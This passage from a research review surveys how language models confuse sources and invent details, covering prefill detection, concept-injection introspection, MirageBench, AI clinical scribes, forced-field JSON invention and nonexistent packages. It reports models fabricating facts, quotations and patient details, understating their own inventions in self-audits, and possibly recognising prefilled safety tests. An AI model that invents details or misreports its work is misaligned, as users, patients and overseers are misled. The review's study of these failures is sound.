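The model then stopped reporting the prefill. Before the swap, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99% across five topics. The swap reduced this to below 1% in four topics and 16% in the other. In all eight topics tested, a swap in the opposite direction could make the model report answers it had written freely as prefilled. G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with an intention it stored while reading the request. But the stored numbers also encode the content of the request, so the model may have compared its answer with a different request. The Claude experiment is less open to this objection because Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the original sentence.

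G. and Lindsey found another sign that models detect their own writing. Each of five models was more certain of its next token when it continued its own text than when it continued another model's. The signal behind this difference did not affect Llama's answer about prefilling, so a model can apparently hold information about who wrote a text without using it to answer a question about authorship. In a different model, OLMo 3 32B, the difference was essentially absent after pretraining and appeared during post-training. That makes sense, because pretraining never includes the model's own output, so recognising it would bring no benefit.

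Safety researchers often use prefilled text in their tests of language models. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues examine whether frontier models recognise such text, and warn that these tests could lose their validity if models recognise the tampering and act on it.

### When internal content passes for input

Other researchers have paid more attention to a related experiment of Lindsey's, in which the model has to notice a concept added to its activations and name it. Claude Opus 4.1 managed this in about 20% of trials, and never reported a concept when Lindsey had added none. Results from open models are weaker:

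- *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials, although these covered only two concepts and used a compressed version of the model.
- Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something was unusual without reliably identifying it. They tended to make up a common, concrete concept instead.
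- *Introspection or entropy?* describes tests in which 14 open models were about as likely to report a named concept when the experimenter had added a different one. Its explanation is that the intervention makes a model less certain of whatever it would otherwise answer.

Some of these failures may occur because the model's answers don't reflect information in its activations. *Latent Introspection* describes a Qwen model that denied that anyone had added a concept, even though its activations contained clear signs of one.

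In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether models can tell an added concept from something they saw. They added the concept of an object to the activations of six models that can process images, and asked each model what it saw and whether it noticed an added "thought". Only Gemma 3 27B reliably identified the objects. With a plain grey image, it named the added object as a thought rather than something it saw in 35% of trials. This rate fell to 3% when the image showed a different object.

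Strengthening the added concept also made Gemma more likely to report seeing the object. On the grey image, such reports rose from 0% at the weakest setting to 51% at a setting four times as strong. Gemma also made the opposite error. With a slightly different prompt, it reported an added thought for 93% of ordinary pictures when nobody had added one, and offered associations such as "loyalty" for a dog.

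In a separate test, the researchers asked for captions of photographs. Added objects appeared in up to 87% of captions, but answers to yes-or-no questions about the pictures changed much less. This resembles the model that puts a piano in the note but would deny that the user mentioned one. The test shows that content active inside a model can enter a description as if it were part of the input. Because the researchers put that content there, the test doesn't measure how often this happens without their intervention.

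### People who write with a chatbot

People also lose track of who contributed what, so a user may not catch what the model misses. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to come up with short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then to write a sentence about each. They did each step either alone or with a chatbot. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and had to say where the idea and the wording came from.

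| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% | 79% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% | 80% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% | 89% |

When participants had written their own sentence about a chatbot's idea, they usually claimed the idea as theirs. Their average confidence about ideas was still between 79 and 85 out of 100 in all four conditions.

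The design probably exaggerates the effect of mixing sources. Participants saw only the finished sentence, and many said they used its style as a clue. Someone who assumed that the idea came from the same source as the sentence would be right only when the two matched, which is roughly the pattern in the table. The mistake is still realistic, because people who return to an old document usually see only the finished text.

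The user who sends Ana the note might therefore later remember adding the piano themselves. If they mention it in another request, it becomes part of what the model was given, and the model can repeat it faithfully.

### Is the comparison with human memory misleading?

One objection to the comparison is that similar scores can have different causes. Ranjan and colleagues explain the better results on supplied words after a delay with the source monitoring framework, which holds that perceived events leave richer sensory and contextual traces. But the models had perceived nothing, and most of them could hardly tell the two kinds of word apart. Models that tended to answer "external" would show the same advantage without any richer trace.

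Part of the human pattern is also missing in the models. When people complete a word pair with a closely related word, they do it with little effort and are then more likely to think they read the word. In the models, source judgements barely changed with how closely the words were related, and in the first experiment closer pairs led to slightly fewer copying errors.

A model can describe itself convincingly without examining anything inside itself, because its training text contains many people describing their thoughts and memories. Words such as "remember" and "intend" make this easy to overlook.

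Researchers can still use the framework as a list of functions to test, without assuming that models have memories like ours. They can test whether a system distinguishes between sources, what information it relies on, and whether it uses that information when it writes. Lindsey takes this approach to introspection, requiring that a model's report about its internal state be accurate, change when that state changes, and not be inferred from the model's own output. Lindsey also requires the model to represent the state as its own before reporting it, but has only indirect evidence for that. None of these requirements implies consciousness or humanlike memory.

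This reply is a convincing defence of the tests, because it matters that a model attributes its own words to the user, whatever the mechanism. But it doesn't justify borrowing the explanations, which need separate evidence from models.

The list of functions should also include telling learned facts from details the model has just invented. Embellishment depends on this distinction, but reality monitoring doesn't cover it because the model generates both. In the word-pair experiments, models made up a word when instructed to, and in the prefilling experiments, they reported whether they had meant to say one. A model could pass both tests and still be unable to tell a date it learned from a date it made up.

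## How often do models invent details, and in which tasks?

How often models invent details depends on the task and on what researchers count. They have measured this in tasks that supply as little as three facts about a user or as much as a complete text to translate.

### Writing about a user from three facts

The largest count comes from MirageBench, a test by Sun and colleagues that gives a model three facts about each of 150 invented users. One user is a software engineer in Seattle who went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over their coffee. Twelve models, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.5, did six writing tasks for each user and were instructed to be "specific and personalized". Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the answers and sorted them into the four classes.

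Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims were unsupported, meaning that the judge classed them as stereotypes or fabrications. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate and Qwen3-8B the highest. On average, 31% of a model's claims were fabrications and 10.5% were stereotypes, while only 26% restated something the user had said. The rate varied more between tasks than between models:

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Unsupported in total |
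|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15% | 27% | 20% | 38% | 58% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12% | 40% | 8% | 40% | 48% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22% | 38% | 9% | 31% | 40% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26% | 35% | 10% | 29% | 39% |
| Write a dating profile | 34% | 38% | 5% | 24% | 29% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 40% | 33% | 9% | 18% | 27% |

(The paper's abstract gives 59% for the first task.) Models invented more when a task asked about things the three facts didn't reveal. A model can base a gift on a stated hobby, such as a chalk bag for a climber. But the facts didn't describe the user's home, so the models added warm lighting, comfortable seating and a few plants. The letters contained fewer stereotypes and more outright fabrication. They praised the user's exceptional leadership or mentoring of junior colleagues, as such letters usually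 do.

Some of these tasks ask for invention. The first prompt asks the model to describe what it *thinks* the user's home looks like, which invites a guess. The judge had to count unsupported claims even when the request seemed to require them, and it had no separate class for open guesses. "You probably have a modern apartment" could count against a model as much as "you have a modern apartment", although only the second is an embellishment. The question about stress has the same problem. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their rate is an upper bound for tasks that take unstated facts for granted. In the itinerary task, for example, even the claim that the user is planning a weekend trip counts as unsupported.

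The objection is right about those two tasks, but about 37% of the claims in the other four are still unsupported, compared with 42% across all six. The letter of recommendation is the most worrying case, because an employer may rely on it. The user did ask for a convincing letter, and Sun and colleagues suggest that models face pressure to invent details in such genres because a refusal would be unhelpful. But a model could instead ask what the user has achieved, or leave marked gaps for the user to fill in.

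### Whether models recognise their own inventions

After each answer, the model listed the claims it had made about the user and sorted them into the four classes. Qwen3-8B classified 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classified 49% that way. For Kimi K2.5, the model classified 58% as unsupported and the judge 43%.

Across the twelve models, those with the lowest self-reported rates of invention tended to have the highest rates according to the judge. The rank correlation was −0.60, where −1 means exactly opposite orders and 0 means no relationship. With only twelve models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.90 to +0.06. Without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, the two models with the lowest self-reported rates, the correlation weakens to about −0.33. The results are good evidence that a low self-reported rate doesn't show that a model invents little, but only weak evidence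 that it indicates more invention. Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in how strictly models label claims, with lenient ones labeling nearly everything reasonable.

Self-audits were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. Sun and colleagues divided each model's answers into a better and a worse half according to the judge. They calculated how often a random answer from the worse half had a higher self-reported rate than one from the better half. Chance would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.83, and eight of the twelve scored at least 0.75. Part of this success may come from differences between tasks. Describing a home takes more guesswork than choosing a gift, so a model could beat chance by reporting higher rates for home descriptions, without examining any particular claim.

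Still, most of the models could identify many of their unsupported claims immediately after making them. This suggests that they could work out where a detail came from but didn't use that information while writing, rather than simply losing track of what the user had told them. Another part of the test also supports this explanation. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge marked only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences as incorrect. That figure may not be directly comparable with the 42%, because an inference can be unsupported without being incorrect.

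An invented detail can also outlast the answer it first appeared in. In a small pilot with two users, models updated a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of about 18 inferred attributes to 125. One profile still listed an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The profiles grew partly because the instructions told models to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them. Even so, Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user had contradicted it.

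### A memoir with 366 scenes

MirageBench uses invented people, and its judge had only a short profile of each. Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, examined a book about her own life, for which there are extensive records. In 2025 she used ChatGPT to draft 366 first-person entries for it, one for each day of the year. The documented inputs were a template, two sample entries containing some personal facts, and a quotation for each day. An AI auditor later compared the main scene in every entry with her memoirs, talks and other records.

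| Verdict on the scene | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The records corroborate it | 12 | 3.3% |
| Real person or setting, invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Nothing in the records resembles it | 108 | 29.5% |
| The records contradict it | 19 | 5.2% |

Most of the corroborated scenes came from Renze's public career, such as one about her joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee. Some false claims recurred in different months, including references to an ocean crossing and to children she does not have.

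The models had to produce an anecdote for every day and had very little information about her life, so it is unsurprising that 97% of the scenes lacked corroboration. Some of the uncorroborated scenes may have happened without leaving a record, but a model with no source for them would have been right only by luck, as with the Saturday in Ana's note.

Renze also regenerated 60 of the entries with each of two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, using the same kind of inputs the original models received. None of the 120 new entries contained a corroborated scene. GPT-5.4 then wrote the 60 entries again, this time with excerpts from Renze's records and instructions to use only corroborated material and to say when it didn't know something. Ten of the 60 scenes were corroborated, and the other 50 (83%) were not.

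That is a real improvement, but the 83% doesn't measure how often a model ignores a suitable true story, because the excerpts were matched to the day's quotation and may not always have included one. The four verdicts also don't cover an entry that leaves out the scene rather than inventing one, so such an entry might have counted as a failure.

The audit covers only the life of its author, Renze. An AI system assigned the labels, and Renze ruled on only four points. She discloses that a model drafted the paper and that an earlier version wrongly described the labels as entirely human work. Two more AI raters each reassessed 60 entries to check the labels. Their judgments of whether a scene was corroborated matched the original labels in 95% and 98% of cases. Renze points out that high agreement is easy to reach when almost no scenes are corroborated, but neither rater found more corroborated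 scenes than the original audit had.

The finer categories are much less reliable. When choosing among all four verdicts, one rater agreed with the original auditor in 63% of cases and the other in 82%. For example, in one entry Renze works 80-hour weeks at Evernote. The job is real, but the records don't mention those hours. The original auditor found no basis for the scene, while both raters classed it as an invention in a real setting.

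This matters for the finding that most scenes placed real people or employers in invented events. In a later blind rating of 60 of the original entries, a different AI rater put only 16 in that category and classed 43 as having no basis in the records. That rater saw only selected excerpts from the records, which could explain some of the difference. The audit is therefore much better evidence that the scenes lacked support than of how many mixed fact and fiction.

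### Small additions in translation

Models sometimes add details even when translating. A translator has the complete text and only needs to express it in another language, whereas a memoir writer with no records has to invent things or leave them out. Vasileva and Sim (2026) found such additions while working on commercial translation software at Language Weaver, and describe them in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*

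When models translate, their unwanted output includes endless repetition, refusals to translate, and introductory remarks such as "Certainly!" The kind closest to embellishment is "small but very plausible additions" of a word or two. In one example, an English sentence describes the danger of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation calls it North Korea's. In others, a view of the sea becomes a breathtaking view in Italian, and a large colour screen becomes large and bright.

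Professional translators commented on 197 English–Italian segments and noted added content in 22 of them, or about 11%. The figure doesn't show how often current systems add content, because the translations date from 2023 and the sample was not designed to measure a general rate. Some additions, such as a "please" at the start of a request, are too minor to count as embellishments.

These additions are hard to detect because good translators add words as well. British readers know that "A&E" is a hospital's emergency department, but an Italian reader needs it explained. One model translated "Al's was around the corner" as "Al's *shop* was around the corner", which Vasileva and Sim consider correct. Translators call this *explicitation*, which means stating something that the original only implies. But an original that mentions a sea view does not imply that the view is breathtaking. The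 addition of "North Korea" is harder to judge. The model may have identified the right country from its training, but the original sentence did not name it, and naming it could be politically sensitive.

Vasileva and Sim tried to find additions automatically by looking for two or more consecutive words in the translation that matched nothing in the original. The method found 17 of the 22 additions but also flagged 59 segments in which the translators had marked none. Only three of these false alarms were strictly explicitation. Others arose because one language needed several words for a single word in the other. All five additions it missed were one word long.

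Missing information alone doesn't seem to explain the translation examples, because the original sentences were complete. A tendency to write likely text could explain them. "Breathtaking" is a common description of sea views in holiday advertising, so a model may add the word even though the translation doesn't need it.

### Clinical notes drafted from recorded visits

Many doctors now use *AI scribes*, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before signing it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) examines one in ordinary use at the University of California, Davis. During two months in 2024, 31 physicians used it to create 7,545 notes, and they checked 356 of them for errors.

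Of the 356 notes, 41 (11.5%) contained inaccurate information that nobody had discussed. Nine of these had a potential harm rating of 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Omissions were more common, at 18%. Physicians reported errors including advice about substance abuse that the clinician hadn't given and an unsupported history of osteoporosis.

The 11.5% figure is probably an underestimate. The physicians judged the notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and not against a transcript, so they could easily have missed a plausible invention. They had also volunteered to try the scribe and assessed fewer notes than the researchers had requested, which could bias the figure in either direction. In separate data on 960 notes, physicians left 15% unedited. Taylor and colleagues didn't measure how many invented details remained in the signed notes.

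*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation of an outpatient trial, reports that 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations. These included blood pressure readings, living arrangements and smoking habits that nobody had discussed. The 47% counts people who noticed a problem at least once, so it doesn't measure how many notes contain one.

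In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison with what was said. They ran 142 acted or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and checked the resulting 565 notes against the transcripts. AI reviewers proposed possible errors, and other AI reviewers tried to refute them. At least one error survived in 31% of the notes. Two clinicians examined separate samples of these errors and upheld 32 of 33.

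The 31% covers all kinds of error, including omissions, but invention was a large part of it. When a patient's name was inaudible, one note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. When a patient said the pain had started "yesterday", another note gave a calendar date. The scribes had no access to patient records, and a system with access would be less likely to invent a name. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 25%.

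The strictness of the reviewer affected the result far more. Fox and colleagues had one AI model review the proposed errors in 115 of the notes under two sets of instructions. It found problems in 28% of the notes when told to reject any error it could reasonably dispute, and in 97% when told to accept anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

### What the tasks have in common

We can't rank the tasks directly by these percentages, because the researchers counted different things. A low error rate per sentence can mean a high rate per note when notes are long. Fox and colleagues cite work by Asgari and colleagues (2025), in which doctors marked 1.47% of the sentences in model-written clinical notes as hallucinated. At that rate, if errors occurred independently, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one.

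But the gap between that 1.47% and the 42% of claims in MirageBench is too large to be explained by the unit of counting. A likely reason is how much relevant material the model receives. A recorded consultation contains most of what belongs in the note, whereas a letter of recommendation needs far more than the three facts supplied. The gradient across the six MirageBench tasks and the improvement in the memoir when GPT-5.4 had access to Renze's records both support this explanation.

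The invented details also tend to be typical of the kind of text the model is writing. Letters of recommendation usually praise leadership, and clinical notes usually name the patient. People make similar errors. Some, for example, remembered seeing books in an office that had none. In MirageBench, 45% of claims were unsupported for users who fitted common stereotypes, compared with 37% for users who defied them. All twelve models showed a difference in this direction. Models may rely more readily on typical traits when the known facts fit a familiar type. The facts about the less typical users may also have been more informative.

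Sometimes a model writes what is typical even when the supplied material rules it out. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at that point but couldn't. The note still included a physical examination section that described the patient's rash.

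## Why do required fields, false premises and requests for length produce more invention?

The wording and format of a request can affect how much a model invents, even when the model and the facts stay the same. For example, AI scribes have described a physical examination after a telephone call, possibly because clinical notes usually have a section for one.

### One question in three formats

Companies often want a model's answer as data that other software can read. A firm that sorts complaints, for example, may use a form with one field for the customer's mood and another for the main problem. Developers describe the form in a *schema*, which lists the fields and the values each can take. The model fills in the form using JSON, a standard text format for data.

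Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested what models do when a form has fields for things they can't know. The main test uses 40 made-up social media posts. Each shows how many likes and replies it received, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting, in three formats:

1. Two to four sentences of prose.
2. A form in which every field has a way out. The model can enter "insufficient evidence" in fields with a fixed list of values, and leave the others empty.
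3. A form with required fields and no way out. The model must choose a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and quote a typical reaction.

Usman proposes two metrics. The *Coerced Fabrication Rate* is the share of answers in the third format that state concrete values for things the input doesn't reveal. The *Escape Utilization Rate* is the share of answers in the second format that don't state such values. A short program calculates both by checking the fields, while another language model judges the prose.

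| Model | Invented in prose | Invented with a way out | Invented with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in all 40 forms with required fields, in one of 40 prose answers, and in none of the forms that gave it an option not to answer. In one of the forms with required fields, it described opinion as "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen.

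Ignorance can't explain this jump, because GPT-5.5 lacked the same information in all three formats and, in prose, identified it as missing in 39 of 40 trials. A second test is stronger evidence, because the model identified the gap and filled it in the same answer. Usman wrote 20 support tickets with details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, plus a note that nobody had transcribed the call. In the required form, GPT-5.5 entered a mood for the customer, such as "frustrated", on all 20 tickets, but it never invented a quotation and wrote in that field that none was available.

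The difference is probably that the quotation field accepts any text, including a disclaimer, while the mood field accepts only the listed moods. GPT-5.5 therefore seems to have tracked which information was missing, but reported this only where the form allowed it. Usman concludes that invention is concentrated in fields that can't hold a disclaimer, and counts lists with a minimum length among them. The evidence on lists is mixed. GPT-5.5 invented complaints for only 3 of the 20 tickets, perhaps because a list of free text can also hold a disclaimer, but it invented themes for the social media posts.

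When the information is missing and a required field has no "unknown" option, no valid answer is honest, so the Coerced Fabrication Rate largely measures whether a model will break the format. A manager who later reads "frustrated" in a database didn't ask for a guess and can't tell that it is one. The developer arguably did ask for a guess by making the field compulsory, and "frustrated" isn't an unreasonable one for someone who has already contacted support three times.

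### Refusals, unused options and ignored instructions

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required form in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't do so honestly. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 39 of 53, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually filled it in with invented details. Usman argues that the refusals come from training rather than size, since Sonnet is larger than Haiku. The results count against a simple rule that larger models are more honest, but they don't show what in the training made the difference, because the models also differ in age and other ways.

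None of the three Claude models invented anything about the support tickets in any format. Usman suggests that training discourages inventing one person's words more than it discourages describing a crowd, but also notes that the ticket form asks for a verbatim quotation, which makes the missing information more obvious. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every field correctly, so general caution doesn't explain the refusals.

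Refusing causes a practical problem, because software that expects JSON will treat Haiku's explanation as an error. On the tickets, Opus instead returned JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. That still doesn't match the form, but a developer could write software to handle it.

An option to leave fields unanswered made little difference for most of the open models. Usman tested five of them with *constrained decoding*, in which the software blocks any token that would break the schema. The models couldn't refuse in prose, but the schema let them answer "insufficient evidence" or leave a field empty. In 200 trials (203 according to the text), they did so 12 times for a field about how controversial the post was, and never for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation.

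The evidence doesn't establish Usman's reading of this, which is that models refuse to use the option when it would leave them without an answer. All 12 uses came from two models, and "positive" may be much more likely to appear in a sentiment field than a phrase rarely found in forms. The same five models invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, so the form can't be the main cause of their inventions. Of the thirteen models, only GPT-5.5 went from almost never inventing to always doing so.

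Usman also told six models not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no data on reactions. In an earlier version of the prose task, this instruction had cut invention from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference to GPT-5.5 or three of the open models. Phi-4 did stop inventing and left every field empty. Opus had mostly avoided inventing even without the instruction. A developer who tests an instruction in prose and then switches to a form could therefore lose its protection without noticing.

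Usman worked alone and ran 40 trials for most combinations of model and format, 20 for the tickets and only ten per model for the instruction. Chance can't plausibly explain GPT-5.5's jump, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 0% to 13% in prose and from 91% to 100% with required fields. How far the result generalises is much less certain. Usman tested two kinds of made-up document, both in English, and Sonnet's results differed completely between them. The GPT and Claude models also ran inside coding tools that may add hidden instructions. Usman expects these instructions to weaken the effect, but they might instead tell a model to follow formats strictly.

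Newer models may also behave differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs, but that it abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions it must answer from memory. Progress on one kind of invention therefore may not carry over to another.

### Required fields in ordinary software

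Developers can easily create the third format by accident. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide to its tool for filling in schemas, tells them to mark every field as required. If they want the model to be able to leave a field empty, they have to allow null values themselves. The guide warns that a model will always try to follow the schema and may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to the schema. It recommends telling the model what to return in such cases, although GPT-5.5 ignored a similar instruction in Usman's test.

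Two benchmarks for structured output check for invented values, although Usman writes that such benchmarks score only fields that have an answer. Both are called *ExtractBench* (2026). The one released in February records a separate error when a model enters a value that the source document doesn't contain. The one from July gives credit for leaving a field empty when the document has no value for it, and lowers the score for an invented value.

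Tool calls can lead a model to invent details for the same reason, because a tool usually needs certain values before it will run. In a conversation, though, the model can ask for a missing value, which most forms don't allow. In an example from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user asks an assistant to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The assistant adds Apple. The user then names Zeta Corp, and the watchlist ends up with both. After the researchers retrained the model, it asked for the name first. Some models ask without special training. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B responds to "fill up my car" by asking how many litres the user wants.

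### Asking for more words

A word count, like a request for citations, requires a certain amount of material whether or not the model has it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. Another model split each answer into single claims and checked them against Wikipedia, then against a Google search if Wikipedia didn't support them.

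The share of supported claims in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. Longer texts also contain more claims. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography contains nearly nine times as many unsupported claims as a 100-word one.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline:

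- *Errors cause more errors.* An unsupported claim made the next claim only slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, and had no clear effect further on. The researchers also put a false detail in the first sentence, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and had the model continue. About 91% of the later claims were supported with or without the false detail.
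- *Long text makes a model less accurate.* They asked for a section about a person's early life and then 200 words about their career. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words barely changed the accuracy of the second, which went from 92.5% to 92.3%.
- *The model runs out of facts it knows well.* They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. Covering two parts raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

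They conclude that running out of reliable facts is the main cause. For early life and career, accuracy was 88.3% when each topic got 200 words and 86.0% when each got 400. If the first 200 words of the longer text were as accurate as the shorter text, the next 200 were about 84% accurate.

This is reasonable evidence, but it is indirect, because nobody checked which facts GPT-4o had learned. Facts that appear late in a long answer also tend to be more obscure, so the checker may have failed to find support for some that were true. One of the paper's examples also fits the explanation poorly. GPT-4o's 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly gives 2009 as the year he became a chief justice. The 100-word version dates the start of his term to February 2010, so the model hadn't run out of facts about the appointment.

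The test of whether errors cause more errors is also narrower than it looks. A birth date that is wrong by a year gives a model much less to build on than an invented event like Ana's piano, and this experiment doesn't measure how often such an event leads to further inventions. It also measures only whether claims are true, not where they came from.

### Asking about things that do not exist

A request can also contain a mistake that the model then builds on. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that no one could satisfy. Some asked for an algorithm that mathematics rules out. Others named a software package (ready-made code that programmers download) that nobody had published. The models gave an answer that relied on something nonexistent or impossible in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. In the other 15%, they gave a sound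 answer in another way, for instance by correcting a misspelled name.

The inventions were often very specific. When asked to use a nonexistent package called regex_jit, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the package's version number as 0.1.0 and described how it worked. When another request relied on a guarantee about memory that Intel's processors don't offer, gpt-oss 120B supported the false guarantee with a made-up quotation from Intel's manual.

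The user supplied the package name, like the false claim about Ana's van, but the model made up the version number. Such inventions also create a security risk, because an attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models often accept or invent, and wait for programmers to install it.

The models did worst on requests that looked ordinary. They accepted 94% of the fictional packages for npm, the main JavaScript registry, but only 14% of misspelled names of real packages. They made something up in 64% of answers to requests presented as work on internal documentation, and in 43% to 44% when the user asked a casual question or claimed to be learning. Each request appeared with only one of these framings, so the comparison is between different requests. The order stayed the same after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the type of request, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap is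 wide (8 to 34 percentage points).

Missing information is a more plausible cause here than in Usman's test. The context shows that a post has no replies, but it doesn't list every package that exists, and programmers publish new ones after a model's training ends. The effect of model size fits this explanation. The rate of invention fell from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in the largest for theoretical impossibilities, but only from 88% to 61% for plausible things that don't exist. A larger model may have learned more theorems but still be unable to detect that a name is missing from a registry.

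But ignorance doesn't explain every case. In about 19% of the inventions, the model warned that something might not exist or might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. That percentage is approximate because the automatic judge and a human agreed on this finer classification in only 67% of the cases they compared. The models wrongly refused a request they could satisfy only once in 1,547 answers, so they had room to refuse more often. All 17 models have open weights, and the results may not apply to the strongest proprietary models.

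In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real terms and names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept only those that never appeared in a text collection of over 2 trillion tokens. They asked models whether each thing existed, or assumed that it did and asked for its meaning, date or place. Any answer that didn't abstain counted as a hallucination.

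| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Names: does it exist? | Names: what does it refer to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 29.3% | 28.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning setting | 4.1% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 47.5% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 7.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never claimed that an invented term existed, yet it explained what such terms meant in 35% of cases. Like GPT-5.5, it answered one version of the request better than another. But it did no better on names when asked directly whether they existed. It also gave dates for only 2.3% of the terms, even though asking when a term originated presumes that it exists just as much as asking what it means.

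Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning allows a wider range of plausible answers than one about a date. For some terms, a model can also infer a meaning from their parts. "Levamisole dermatitis", one of the invented terms, would naturally mean a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. Defining it confidently is still a mistake, but a smaller one than inventing the year it was discovered.

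Even when a model correctly declines to answer, it can still invent details. Jung and Gonen checked 64 answers in which models had abstained, and 11 of them included false or made-up claims about something related. They also observed that commercial chatbots often abstain after a web search finds nothing. An empty search provides evidence that something doesn't exist, which the model otherwise lacks, but searching helps less with rare terms that do return a few results.

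### Witnesses who must answer

Interviewers in forced confabulation experiments put similar pressure on witnesses by requiring them to answer questions with false premises. Like GPT-5.5, people often decline to answer when they have that option, as Ackerman and Goldsmith found when they let people say "I don't know."

The experiments on witnesses test whether people later remember their inventions as real. The inventions themselves are expected, because the interviewer tells people to guess. Usman and the other researchers measure only the invention, so their results can't show whether a model later mistakes its own forced answer for something it was given.

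A witness under pressure can also hesitate, sound doubtful or stay silent, so the interviewer knows that the answer is a guess. But constrained decoding removes refusal from the possible outputs. A later reader of the completed form sees the same word in the mood field whether or not the customer spoke.

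## Why does training on text teach a model to fill gaps?

A required field explains why a model enters a mood for a customer it knows nothing about. Pretraining offers an explanation for details that nothing requires, such as a piano in a thank-you note. It teaches a model to continue text as people usually do, and people who write letters or news reports usually know things that the model doesn't.

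For each token in a training passage, the software computes the *loss*, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token based on the text before it. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 4.6 if it was only 1%. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, which is smallest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows such text. The software computes the loss the same way whether or not the earlier text contained the information needed to get the token right.

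### A figure for the charity run

Suppose the training text includes thousands of local news reports about charity runs, and 95% of them say the run raised a specific amount, such as £4,180, while the other 5% say only that it raised "money". No single amount appears in more than 3% of the reports. A user then asks for a short report on last weekend's run and doesn't mention an amount.

A model fresh from pretraining will give an amount about 95% of the time, and any amount it gives has at most a 3% chance of being right. It includes a figure because the genre calls for one, but the value is close to arbitrary.

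A model that always chose the likeliest token would still invent an amount. It writes one token at a time, and its first choice is between "money", which has a probability of 5%, and a pound sign, which has a probability of 95%. Once it has written the pound sign, a number has to follow, even though "money" was more likely than any single amount. A more cautious model would do badly in pretraining. If it reversed the two probabilities, its average loss for this choice would be about 2.8, compared with 0.2 for a model that matched the reports.

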